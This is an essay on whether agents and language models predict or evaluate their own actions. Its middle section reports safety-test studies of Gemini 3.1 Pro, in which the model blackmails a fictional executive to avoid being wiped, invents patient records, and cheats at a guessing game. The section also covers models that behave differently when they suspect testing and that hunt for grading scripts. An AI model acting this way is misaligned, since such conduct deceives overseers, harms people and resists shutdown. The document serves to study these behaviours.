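If the agent sometimes finds a full box and an empty one directly in front of it, it takes the full one, because this choice doesn't depend on any later action. Each such choice doubles the odds that it always takes the better option. The predicted chance rises to 0.67 after one choice and 0.75 after two, and from then on the agent goes right. It behaves as if it had planned two steps ahead, although it only compares the actions available at the current step. Leela's policy output similarly learns to predict a search. Engineers had adopted this kind of training because it worked, and Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical basis for it.

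Their main theorem states that

E[V\*(h) − V_S(h)] → 0

as the history gets longer, where V\* is the value of acting as AIXI would and V_S is the value of acting as Self-AIXI does. Both values are calculated from the agent's own beliefs about its environment. In tests of computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. However, the approximation used Monte Carlo tree search to estimate the Q-values, so it still relied on search.

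The theorem makes two substantial assumptions. The first is that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. The second is that the expected shortfall from optimal play is not much larger after the worst available action than after the actions the agent takes. If each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by a tenth, the shortfall can be at most about 11% larger. This rules out the trap that the agent in the example falls into if it never meets the simpler choices. It then always goes left, never enters the room with the boxes, and never learns that it would take the full box. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the second assumption except in exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

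The agent in this design still evaluates actions. It predicts its later actions instead of searching through them, but it compares Q-values at the current step. An agent that skipped this comparison and just did what it predicted would at first take the full box only 60% of the time, and its later behaviour would depend heavily on its initial habits.

The self-model is like the detective's list by Anscombe's criterion, because when the agent does something it thought unlikely, Bayes' rule corrects the self-model, not the action. People may not have to rely on their record. *Prediction and Decision* argues that they can go directly from their reasons for an action to the belief that they will do it, unless something shows that they can't rely on themselves. A person at the two doors would decide to take the full box and go right the first time.

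### Agents that are part of the world they model

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it treats its own actions as evidence only about its policy. This is a drawback when the environment contains a copy of the agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Each hypothesis describes a *universe*, which is the agent's policy together with its environment, and the agent uses both its actions and its observations to update the weights on these hypotheses. Its own action can then be evidence about what other agents will do. The simplest version of the agent chooses as Self-AIXI does. It predicts what would follow each action, including its own later behaviour, and compares the expected rewards.

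This makes a difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and d the same probability given that the agent defects. The expected payoff is then 2c for cooperating and 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d for defecting. Self-AIXI's separate beliefs make c and d equal, so its expected payoff is always 1 higher for defecting. An agent with beliefs about whole universes will cooperate if c exceeds d by more than a half.

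Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice, and a 20% chance that the other player is unrelated and will cooperate half the time. If the agent considers its two actions equally likely beforehand, c is 0.9 and d is 0.1. Cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2, so the agent cooperates.

This reasoning follows *evidential* decision theory, which values an action by what it would be evidence for. *Causal* decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it permits cooperation. The evidential theory also suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. These are good reasons for a designer to choose the theory, but a causal decision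 theorist needn't accept them as reasons to cooperate.

The agent's self-model also limits how certain the agent can be about what it will do. To compare cooperating with defecting, the agent has to calculate what it would expect if it defected. This conditional probability is undefined if the probability of defecting is zero, because calculating it means dividing by that probability. The theory therefore requires every action to have a nonzero probability, which is similar to the weak thesis about deliberation.

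Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind, if they plan fully, eventually approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* in repeated games. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are almost right about what the agents actually do. But an agent can still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. It might believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never change and never discover the mistake, just as Self-AIXI never enters the room.

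The proof assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the actual universe. This is hard to arrange because adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses can change what the first agent does. That can change the second agent's best policy, and the new best policy may be missing from the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it, and similar methods supply the set of policies that the Self-AIXI theorem had assumed. Their agents give more weight to universes with short descriptions. Two similar agents take less space to describe than two unrelated ones, so the agents start out expecting to be somewhat similar to each other.

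Another interpretation of these agents assumes that every possible universe is deterministic, so each one already fixes all of the agent's actions and rewards. An action rules out the universes in which the agent does something else, so the agent acts as if it were choosing which universe it lives in. Everything, including the agent's own actions, is then something to predict, but the agent still picks the action whose remaining universes have the highest average reward.

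### Choosing among beliefs that come true

The agents described so far form predictions and then choose an action. Abram Demski's *FixDT* describes fixed-point decision theory, in which an agent's only choice is what to believe. Many of the ideas come from Scott Garrabrant and other researchers. Demski begins with the example of magic that works only for people who believe in it, so anyone who wants it to work should believe that it will.

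In this theory, an agent's beliefs are a function f from probabilities to probabilities. If the agent adopts probabilities p, then f(p) are the probabilities it thinks would be accurate. The agent must adopt a fixed point, where f(p) = p, so that it still considers its probabilities accurate after adopting them. Among the fixed points, it must choose one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run whenever the robot thinks the motor is more likely than not to run. A firm belief that the motor will run then makes itself true, and so does a firm belief that it won't. Both beliefs are fixed points, so the robot adopts whichever leads to the better outcome. It doesn't need a separate list of actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to the robot's beliefs.

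Some functions have no fixed point. For example, a lamp might turn on exactly when the agent's probability that it will turn on is below one half. The lamp is then certain to turn on if the probability is below one half and certain to stay off otherwise, so no probability matches the outcome. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), people usually respond to such puzzles by denying either that an accurate prediction is possible or that anything can defy it. FixDT requires f to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. The agent then has to model the lamp's chance of turning on as falling steeply, but not instantly, as the agent's own probability passes one half, and it can settle on a probability near that value. Demski describes this as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself.

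Expected utility has the same role in FixDT as preferences have in Joyce's version of Velleman's theory. FixDT fits the search description better than Self-AIXI does, because it scores whole sets of self-consistent beliefs and adopts the best one.

Demski doubts that an agent could learn which beliefs come true. Suppose the motor runs with exactly the probability that the robot assigns, so the true function is f(p) = p and every probability is a fixed point. If the robot gives equal weight to this hypothesis and a false one, g(p) = p/2, its overall function is 0.75p, whose only fixed point is zero. The robot therefore believes that the motor won't run, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the false one never loses weight, and the robot never learns that it could have run the motor.

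Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. With the threshold motor, a probability of 0.9 makes the motor run every time, so experience pushes the probability up towards 1. A fixed point that attracts nearby beliefs like this may be learnable. One that repels them probably isn't, since after any small error the evidence moves beliefs further away. But whether a fixed point attracts beliefs depends on how the world responds to them, and the fixed point with the best outcome may be one that repels them.

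### Goals as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, offers a possible way for an agent to come to expect outcomes because they are good. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by changing the world. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives the example of predicting that he will soon be holding a cup of tea. He can reduce the error by correcting the prediction or by picking up the cup.

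A system that only reduced its prediction errors would tend to seek out predictable surroundings. Critics of the theory therefore ask why such a system wouldn't stay in a dark, quiet room. Kulveit says the usual solution is to add *fixed priors*, which are predictions that never update. For example, evolution might have fixed a prediction of normal body temperature. When the body cools, the prediction stays the same, so the person has to warm up. People then learn other predictions that help fulfill it, such as the expectation that they will be wearing a sweater outside.

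Filan asks how to reconcile this with the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires. He points out that someone who predicts seeing a cup shouldn't be able to satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of one. Kulveit replies that similar mathematics can describe both perception and action. That may be true, but it doesn't remove the difference in direction of fit. If a system acts to make a prediction true and never revises it in response to evidence, the prediction is like the shopper's list, and calling it a "prior" obscures the fact that it is a preference.

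The mathematics makes this clearer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the agent a goal distribution g, which states how likely each observation would be if things went as the agent wants. The agent picks the policy with the lowest value of

Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z;x),

where x is an observation, z is the hidden state of the world and both sums run over future steps. The first part is low when the agent expects observations that g makes likely. The second part rewards the agent for the information it expects an observation to give about the hidden state.

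Suppose g gives "warm" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2, so −log g is 0.22 for "warm" and 1.61 for "cold". If the agent expects to be warm 95% of the time with a coat and 30% of the time without one, the expected value of −log g is 0.29 with the coat and 1.19 without it. The coat has the lower value, so the agent puts it on, assuming both choices are equally informative. An ordinary utility maximiser would make the same choice if "warm" had a utility of −0.22 and "cold" −1.61. Levine shows that the first part of the formula is always expected utility with the sign reversed, and that any bounded utility over observations corresponds to some g.

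So the agent evaluates its policies, and its goal distribution, g, isn't a forecast. The agent has a separate distribution for what it expects to observe, and using that in place of g would bring back the dark room problem. The second part of the formula adds a direct preference for learning, whereas a utility maximiser values information only when it could help with a later choice.

Demski considers two ways to repair FixDT with active inference. The first is to build motors that bias the agent's probabilities towards success before acting on them, which would make good outcomes easier to learn. But the more a motor does this, the more of the decision it makes. In the extreme case, the motor would take the agent's beliefs and work out the best action, as in ordinary decision theory.

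The second repair is to bias the probabilities themselves. In Demski's example, a news network forecasts bank runs, and its forecasts help cause them. About 5% more occur than it forecasts, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers. A forecast of 100 leads to 105 bank runs, and a forecast of 105 leads to about 110. If the network cuts its next forecast of 105 by 10%, to 94.5, only about 99 should follow. However, the published number is then no longer the network's real estimate, and viewers who notice the cut can cancel its effect by adding the 10% back.

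### Small forces on beliefs

FixDT still needs a final step that finds all the self-consistent sets of beliefs and picks the best. One attempt to avoid this step models an agent as a *belief web*, in which each belief is roughly consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with every other belief. As in FixDT, actions are beliefs that make themselves true. Goals are also beliefs, but they are not fixed.

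The runner believes she has a 0.36 chance of winning if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. She thinks there is a 0.25 chance that she will train, so her overall chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. Now suppose her goal is represented as a fixed belief that she has a 0.28 chance of winning. Her beliefs are consistent again if she raises her estimate of the chance that she will train to 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. Her belief about training is self-fulfilling, so she becomes more likely to train.

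This moves her in the right direction, but it has two faults. First, if she wants to win and training has no downside, she should train for certain. The figure of 0.75 is the probability that she trained given that she wins, which Bayes' rule gives as 0.09/0.12. It depends on arbitrary starting numbers, and would have been 0.9 if she had started with a 0.5 chance of training. Second, she can set a goal too high. Even certain training gives her only a 0.36 chance of winning, so if she fixes her belief in winning at 0.5, no action can make her beliefs consistent. She would have to change something else, perhaps by exaggerating how much training helps, and such errors could spread to her other beliefs.

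The proposed repair replaces the fixed belief with a small upward force on it, called a *drive*. Evidence acts as an *anchor* that holds other beliefs in place, like a spring. The drive stretches the spring slightly, which makes the runner a little too optimistic about what training achieves, but a drive one-tenth as strong stretches it only one-tenth as far. Evidence does not anchor her belief about whether she will train, because whatever value that belief takes will turn out to be accurate. Even a very weak drive can therefore push it up to 1. As the drive gets weaker, her beliefs about the world approach full accuracy, and she still trains.

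These forces seem to be evaluations. The pull towards training is the strength of the drive multiplied by 0.36 − 0.04, the difference training makes to her chance of winning. If winning is the reward, this is the difference between two Q-values. If she also has a drive to feel rested, and training lowers her chance of feeling rested from 0.9 to 0.5, the pull towards training becomes 0.32a − 0.40b, where a is the strength of the drive to win and b is the strength of the drive to feel rested. She trains if a is more than 1.25 times b. Someone maximising expected utility, with utilities of a for winning and b for feeling rested, would make the same choice.

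Unlike a FixDT agent, a belief web doesn't explicitly compare complete alternatives, so it could get stuck. Suppose an agent can win a race only if it both trains and enters, and it is certain that it will do neither. Neither step helps without the other, so the drive to win doesn't shift either belief. A FixDT agent would compare doing both with doing neither and choose to do both. It isn't yet clear how to prevent belief webs from getting stuck like this, but one suggestion is to let the agent explore hypothetical situations without interference from its current beliefs.

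Leaving out the explicit choice also helps describe people, who often know what would be best but don't do it. In a belief web, whether the agent expects to take an action depends on its habits and self-image as well as on whether it judges the action best. For example, a former alcoholic who builds a strong identity as a sober person can more easily predict, and therefore choose, another day without drinking.

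### Whether planning needs self-prediction

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, rejects the idea that prediction and planning are the same thing. To get out of bed, he puts an image of himself getting up into his pending motor plan and lets his body carry it out. The image feels like a prediction, but he says he isn't trying to make something true by believing it. He calls the image a "pseudo-prediction" because its role is to control his movements.

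In his view, the human brain happens to reuse some predictive machinery for control, but planners in general don't have to. His counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which kept prediction and planning separate and worked well. Deep Blue is enough to refute the claim that every successful planner must act on self-fulfilling predictions, but it doesn't show that separating prediction from planning is practical for every problem.

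A commenter under Yudkowsky's post accepts the distinction when there are only a few possible actions, but doubts that it holds for large plans. Nobody can compare every possible blog post word by word, so a writer decides on one piece at a time. Whether to write for a reader like Alice or one like Bob depends on whether the post will include a certain idea, and whether to include the idea depends on who the post is for. While choosing the reader, the writer has to predict whether they will include the idea, and soon afterward they have to decide whether to include it. The commenter suspects that the same would happen in other intelligent systems.

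Suppose the post in this example is worth 10 with the idea and 2 without it if the writer aims it at Alice, and 4 with the idea and 6 without it if the writer aims it at Bob. A writer who thinks there is a 30% chance of including the idea expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 from writing for Alice and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4 from writing for Bob. The writer chooses Bob and then leaves the idea out, because a post for Bob is better without it. The writer correctly predicted that they would probably leave the idea out, but the post is worth 6, when writing for Alice and including the idea would have made it worth 10.

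The commenter is right that someone who plans in pieces has to forecast their own choices, and here the forecast affects the result. But the writer still chooses by comparing how good the options are at each step, as Self-AIXI does. If the forecast had been above 40%, the same comparison would have favored Alice. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore still holds as one between two roles, although the same question can call for a forecast at one moment and a decision at the next.

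## A chat model in staged safety tests

Self-AIXI and the other formal agents predict their own behaviour, but they still compare how good their options are. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* claims that language models don't make this comparison, and its main example comes from safety testing. Developers often test a chat model by inventing a situation designed to elicit bad behaviour. Models sometimes detect that the situation is staged, and researchers usually expect them to behave better when they do. Google DeepMind found that its model Gemini 3.1 Pro often behaved badly anyway.

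### Gemini in three test environments

In *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team used three public test environments. The first has 40 tasks in which doing the job conflicts with ethics. In one, a model must complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, but some data are missing, so it must either invent them or let the clinic fail. The team ran two versions of each task five times each, for a total of 400 runs.

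The second environment is a guessing game, which the team ran 60 times. The model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program reports "higher" or "lower", but 30% of these reports are false. Even perfect play usually fails, but the model can find and open the file that contains the number. The instructions forbid cheating, and in half the runs they also allow the model to give up.

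In the third environment, which the team ran 100 times, Gemini plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Kyle, the chief technology officer, is about to wipe Alex, and Alex has read emails that reveal Kyle's affair. Nobody else can intervene, so blackmail is the only way to stop him.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each run as ethical or unethical. It also labelled whether Gemini's full written reasoning clearly treated the scenario as staged and, if so, what kind of situation the reasoning took it to be. The team checked many of these labels by hand. When its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as staged, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall, but the rate depended on the kind of situation identified.

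| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical behaviour, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to make it break its rules | Lower |
| A safety test | Lower |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | Higher |
| A simulation or role-play | Higher |

Most of the aware runs were in the second and third rows, so the other two rows are based on fewer examples. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports a rate of about 25% for perceived safety tests. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reliably refused to act unethically in all three environments. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, a small independent study of Gemini 3.1 Pro, also found that the model's rate of misaligned responses varied with its awareness of being tested.

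The table shows an association, and DeepMind's team says it has no direct causal evidence. Gemini might call a scenario a puzzle because it is already working toward the clever solution. In one run, Gemini identified "a classic AI ethics test" in its reasoning, but then manipulated the data and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

### The argument from coherence

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that a system with stable preferences wouldn't vary like this. Such a system might prefer blackmail to being wiped, or prefer to look like a model that accepts being wiped. Either way, it would use its guesses about the tester to get what it wanted, but its preferences would stay the same across settings.

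The essay's alternative explanation is that Gemini infers which world would make the prompt most coherent, then writes what happens there. An affair, a deadline and an unreachable boss look like the set-up for a blackmail story, so the model continues it. In one run, Gemini drafted the threat, wrote that the prompt was a "clear AI safety sandbox" and that the draft "perfectly fits the scenario", then sent it. This is hard to explain if the model was trying to pass a safety test.

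On this account, goals are predictions too. A goal is an outcome that the system thinks is probable and that depends on its own actions. For someone about to drink a glass of water, being hydrated is a goal, but the next sunrise isn't, because it will happen whatever they do. The definition leaves out ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal, and belief webs are meant to fill that gap. The essay also concedes that, with enough computing power, self-predictors might become consistent enough to approximate utility maximisers. Behaviour alone would then no longer distinguish the two.

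### Three rival explanations

A system with stable preferences can also behave differently in different settings, if those preferences take the setting into account. An actor who would never rob a bank will rob one on stage. Suppose a system assigns −10 to blackmailing a real person, −4 to really being wiped and +3 to solving a puzzle. If p is the probability it assigns to the scenario being real, rather than a puzzle that blackmail solves, then blackmail is worth −10p + 3(1 − p) and refusing is worth −4p. With these fixed preferences, the system blackmails Kyle when p is below one third and refuses when p is above it. The difference between the rows of the table is therefore weak evidence against stable preferences.

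The 25% is harder to explain this way, because a system that cares about passing safety tests should refuse when it recognises one. But the judge gave each run a single label, even when Gemini's reasoning included several possibilities, so Gemini may still have given some weight to the puzzle reading. Chat models also pick their words partly at random, so even a well-tuned one sometimes gives a poor answer.

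A second explanation is that Gemini tries to give testers what they want. This accounts for all four rows, since a tester who sets a puzzle wants a solution and one who sets a safety test wants good behaviour. Other models show signs of this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for grading scripts during tests and reason about "what the grader wants". It also reports that reducing models' awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, while increasing that awareness made it less common.

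The guessing game fits this explanation badly, because Gemini often cheated after the instructions had told it not to. Gemini may have taken cheating to be the hidden point of the game, but an explanation that can always appeal to hidden wishes is very hard to refute. Such a motive is usually attributed to reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever a grader accepts, but this also seems not to hold for Gemini. In a later update, Google DeepMind compared the finished model with a version that had gone through only next-token pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two misbehaved in ethical dilemmas, noticed tests and cheated on a programming task at remarkably similar rates. Both of those training stages teach a model to predict text, which fits the self-predictor thesis. But the example conversations used in fine-tuning could also teach a model to please graders, and the comparison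 didn't use the three environments above.

A third explanation is that training gave each model a character with values of its own, and that Gemini's character is unusually keen on solving puzzles. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* suggests that many safety tests signal the bad option so blatantly that a predictive system can't coherently refuse it. The best evidence for the third explanation is that Claude and GPT-5.4 were given the same scenes and did refuse. The most coherent story must therefore depend on more than the scene, including something that differs between models and stays fairly constant across scenes. The essay allows for this by saying that training gives models *priors*, which limit what they can easily simulate. But a prior that leads to refusal across many scenes acts as a preference, much like the fixed priors in active inference.

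Telling Gemini that it is in an alignment test stops the unethical behaviour in these environments. This suggests that its view of the situation affects its actions, but it doesn't favour any one explanation, because the announcement changes both what the tester seems to want and which story is most coherent. A better experiment would change these separately. Researchers could rewrite the emails to make blackmail an even more natural ending, while truthfully telling the model that they hope it will refuse. A model that continues the most coherent story should blackmail more often than it does with the announcement alone, while one that tries to satisfy testers should refuse. A character with firm values shouldn't respond much to either change.

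### Simulators, predictors and characters

The self-predictor thesis develops an older view that a language model simulates characters, which the pseudonymous writer janus put forward in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues put forward in 2023. The best argument for this view is how flexible base models are. The same network can continue a president's speech, a quarrel on a web forum or a villain's monologue, and we can infer little about its behaviour in one from its behaviour in another. A simulator in this sense has no stable core and doesn't act on the world it describes. This is the view's main difficulty in explaining current chat models, which use tools and refuse some requests, such as instructions for building lethal weapons, in a wide range of contexts.

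*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a capable model has to predict much more than one character, because what people write depends on their surroundings, and a model can't predict an author well without also modelling the author's world. The paper compares the training data to the output of a camera pointed at the world, where the "camera" is the whole process by which people write text and developers collect it. On this view, a prompt is evidence about the world. The model infers what circumstances would have led to the text and predicts what would come next in those circumstances. A text about an AI that is minutes from being wiped and happens to learn of an affair most likely comes from a story or a safety test, and a good predictor would continue it accordingly.

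This predictor is *myopic*: it makes each output as accurate as it can, and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict, whereas the self-predictor acts to make its predictions come true. The main difficulty is again that a tuned model has no body of text to match. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also expresses uncertainty about whether predictive modelling is the best framework for such models.

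*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives tuning a larger role. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would respond that way. This explains some otherwise surprising results. Training a model to write insecure code made it express a desire to harm humans, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, almost the same training didn't have this effect. The character may also weigh options, as Gemma 3 may have done when it chose between tasks.

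The main difficulty is determining how much of the model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an AI's goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character or some comes from the network that plays it. They also discuss behaviour that doesn't fit any plausible character. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, then began its answer with "No". Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network that is trying to play the Assistant and doing it badly. That may well be right, but if all strange behaviour can be explained this way, little evidence could count against the theory.

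In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with the thinking that resulted. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person solving an equation isn't thinking about either. Even if the brain also learns by predicting its sensory input, people still do arithmetic by carrying the one. His AI example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, using a method that its training target didn't specify. The network represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares it with other quantities by rotating such curves.

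This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training target that a model can't really think. It is less effective against the self-predictor thesis, which is about the system that training produces. The network's method for line breaks may be strange, but it still produces a forecast of the next token. Alexander shows that training on prediction doesn't have to produce a mind that only predicts, but such training could still have produced one.

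### Asking a model what it would do

According to the self-predictor thesis, capable models should develop models of themselves. Researchers have tested this by asking models about their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?", which the model had to answer without first writing the response. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If only these facts mattered, both should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

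Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no further questions about itself in the training. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

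The paper suggests that the model simulates itself by working out its answer and then reading off the second character. This would explain why models couldn't predict the length of their response or the main character's name in a story they would write, since these depend on text too long to work out in a single pass. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

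Later researchers disagreed about what the advantage means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an objection that models are better at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two 8-billion-parameter models, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training improved their predictions, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

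On the other side, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different patient. Seeing the explanation removed 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong.

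*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the tests closest to the Gemini case. It measured how often 12 models misbehaved, gave in to pressure or answered correctly under various conditions in nine evaluations. The models were then asked to predict these rates. The table shows the correlation between different predictions and a model's actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

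| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI in general, given only a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact test items (average) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

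Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general, and made the answers more flattering. Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. The results don't fully rule out that some models had more self-knowledge than they reported.

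These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of behaviour. The second character of a short answer depends on a computation that the network can run while answering the question. A rate of misbehaviour across hundreds of situations depends on the whole policy, and no single pass through the network needs to represent that rate. The explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues are an intermediate case, since they concern an answer to a particular question and inputs very close to that question. The evidence that models have special access to their own behaviour is therefore fairly good for short, immediate outputs and weak for the conduct that safety tests measure.

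### Forecasting an action and acting through a forecast

A system can forecast its own behaviour accurately without the forecast helping to produce that behaviour. If the self-simulation hypothesis is right, the network works out its answer as usual and then derives the forecast from it. The experiment on changed behaviour also suggests this, because when training changed what GPT-4o did, its forecasts changed accordingly. In Anscombe's terms, these forecasts are like the detective's list. The self-predictor thesis instead requires that changing the forecast changes the behaviour.

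Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a system can simulate itself without having any representation of itself. They compare an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, with one that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that answers a question about itself by running its usual computation may be like the ordinary program.

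Poor forecasts don't refute the thesis either. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a behavior would occur across many hypothetical situations, but the predictions that would guide a model's actions concern the next few words in its present situation. Similarly, a guest can order toast this morning without knowing how often he orders it. Their results do count against the further claim that AI systems already have detailed models of themselves, at least ones they can report.

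In some experiments, training a model on descriptions of a behaviour has led it to show that behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin doing so, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Another model was trained on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations. It then added these annotations when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

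This shows that a model can act on what it has learned about the character it plays, but not that its ordinary behaviour arises this way. The model may also have treated the statements as instructions. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. But almost any fine-tuning can change behaviour, and this training used accurate records.

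False records would be more informative. Suppose a model gives in to pressure 20% of the time. Researchers could train one copy to predict that it gives in 80% of the time, and another copy to predict that a different model does. If only the first copy started giving in much more often, that would be good evidence that its prediction about itself was helping to produce its behaviour.

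## By what standard one description is better

People who agree on what an experiment found can still disagree about whether a network predicts, evaluates or searches, because they judge descriptions by different standards. Some ask how well a description predicts what the network does. Others ask whether it matches the network's internal mechanism, still works when conditions change, or fits what training selected each part to do.

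### Usefulness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we take the *intentional stance* when we predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the *physical stance* when we predict it from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. As List (2025) explains in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. By this standard, a chess network evaluates moves if treating it as something that wants to win is a good way to predict its play.

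The best defence of this standard is that we already apply it to people. We say that a woman took an umbrella because she expected rain, without examining her neurons. Dennett also points out that people are made of cells that are each mindless mechanisms, so mindless parts can't by themselves rule out goals in a computer. The usual objection, which List shares, is that the standard makes agency depend too much on the observer.

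Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the standard into a calculation. A *device* is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* mostly takes the best actions for some goal. An observer who starts out undecided should conclude that

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible agents, and M_device is the same average over devices.

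One test of this used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move from the previous move and the type of square in front of them. Each agent had one balloon as its goal. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agents as under the devices. When it ran in circles, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the devices as under the agents.

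Which description is better depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with a fixed goal, but far worse than treating it as an agent that could switch goals. The same issue arises in the dispute about Gemini's behaviour in staged tests. Gemini looks more like an agent if we allow preferences that take the setting into account than if we consider only preferences that ignore it.

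Which description is better also depends on how the observer weighs simplicity. If shorter programs get more weight regardless of how long they take to run, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a general routine that works out the best actions for a goal. The routine has a fixed length, which limits how much better the agent description can do. Penalising slow programs removes this limit, but Orseau and colleagues note that nearly everything may then look like an agent, because their formula doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty on complicated goals. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame.

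A more basic problem is that one system can have many agent readings. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees acts as if it wants the room near 20 and believes the heater warms it, but also as if it wants the room as far from 20 as possible and believes the heater cools it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system has at least one such reading. This goes further than the earlier result that any policy is optimal for some reward, because the observer can now choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. Any system without randomness even has a reading on which its behaviour is the only optimal one. On that reading, the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible.

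Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly as the system receives new information doesn't exclude strange readings either. McGregor and colleagues show that if a reading fits now, a version of it updated by a rule close to Bayes' rule will fit after the next step. Their formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), therefore questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

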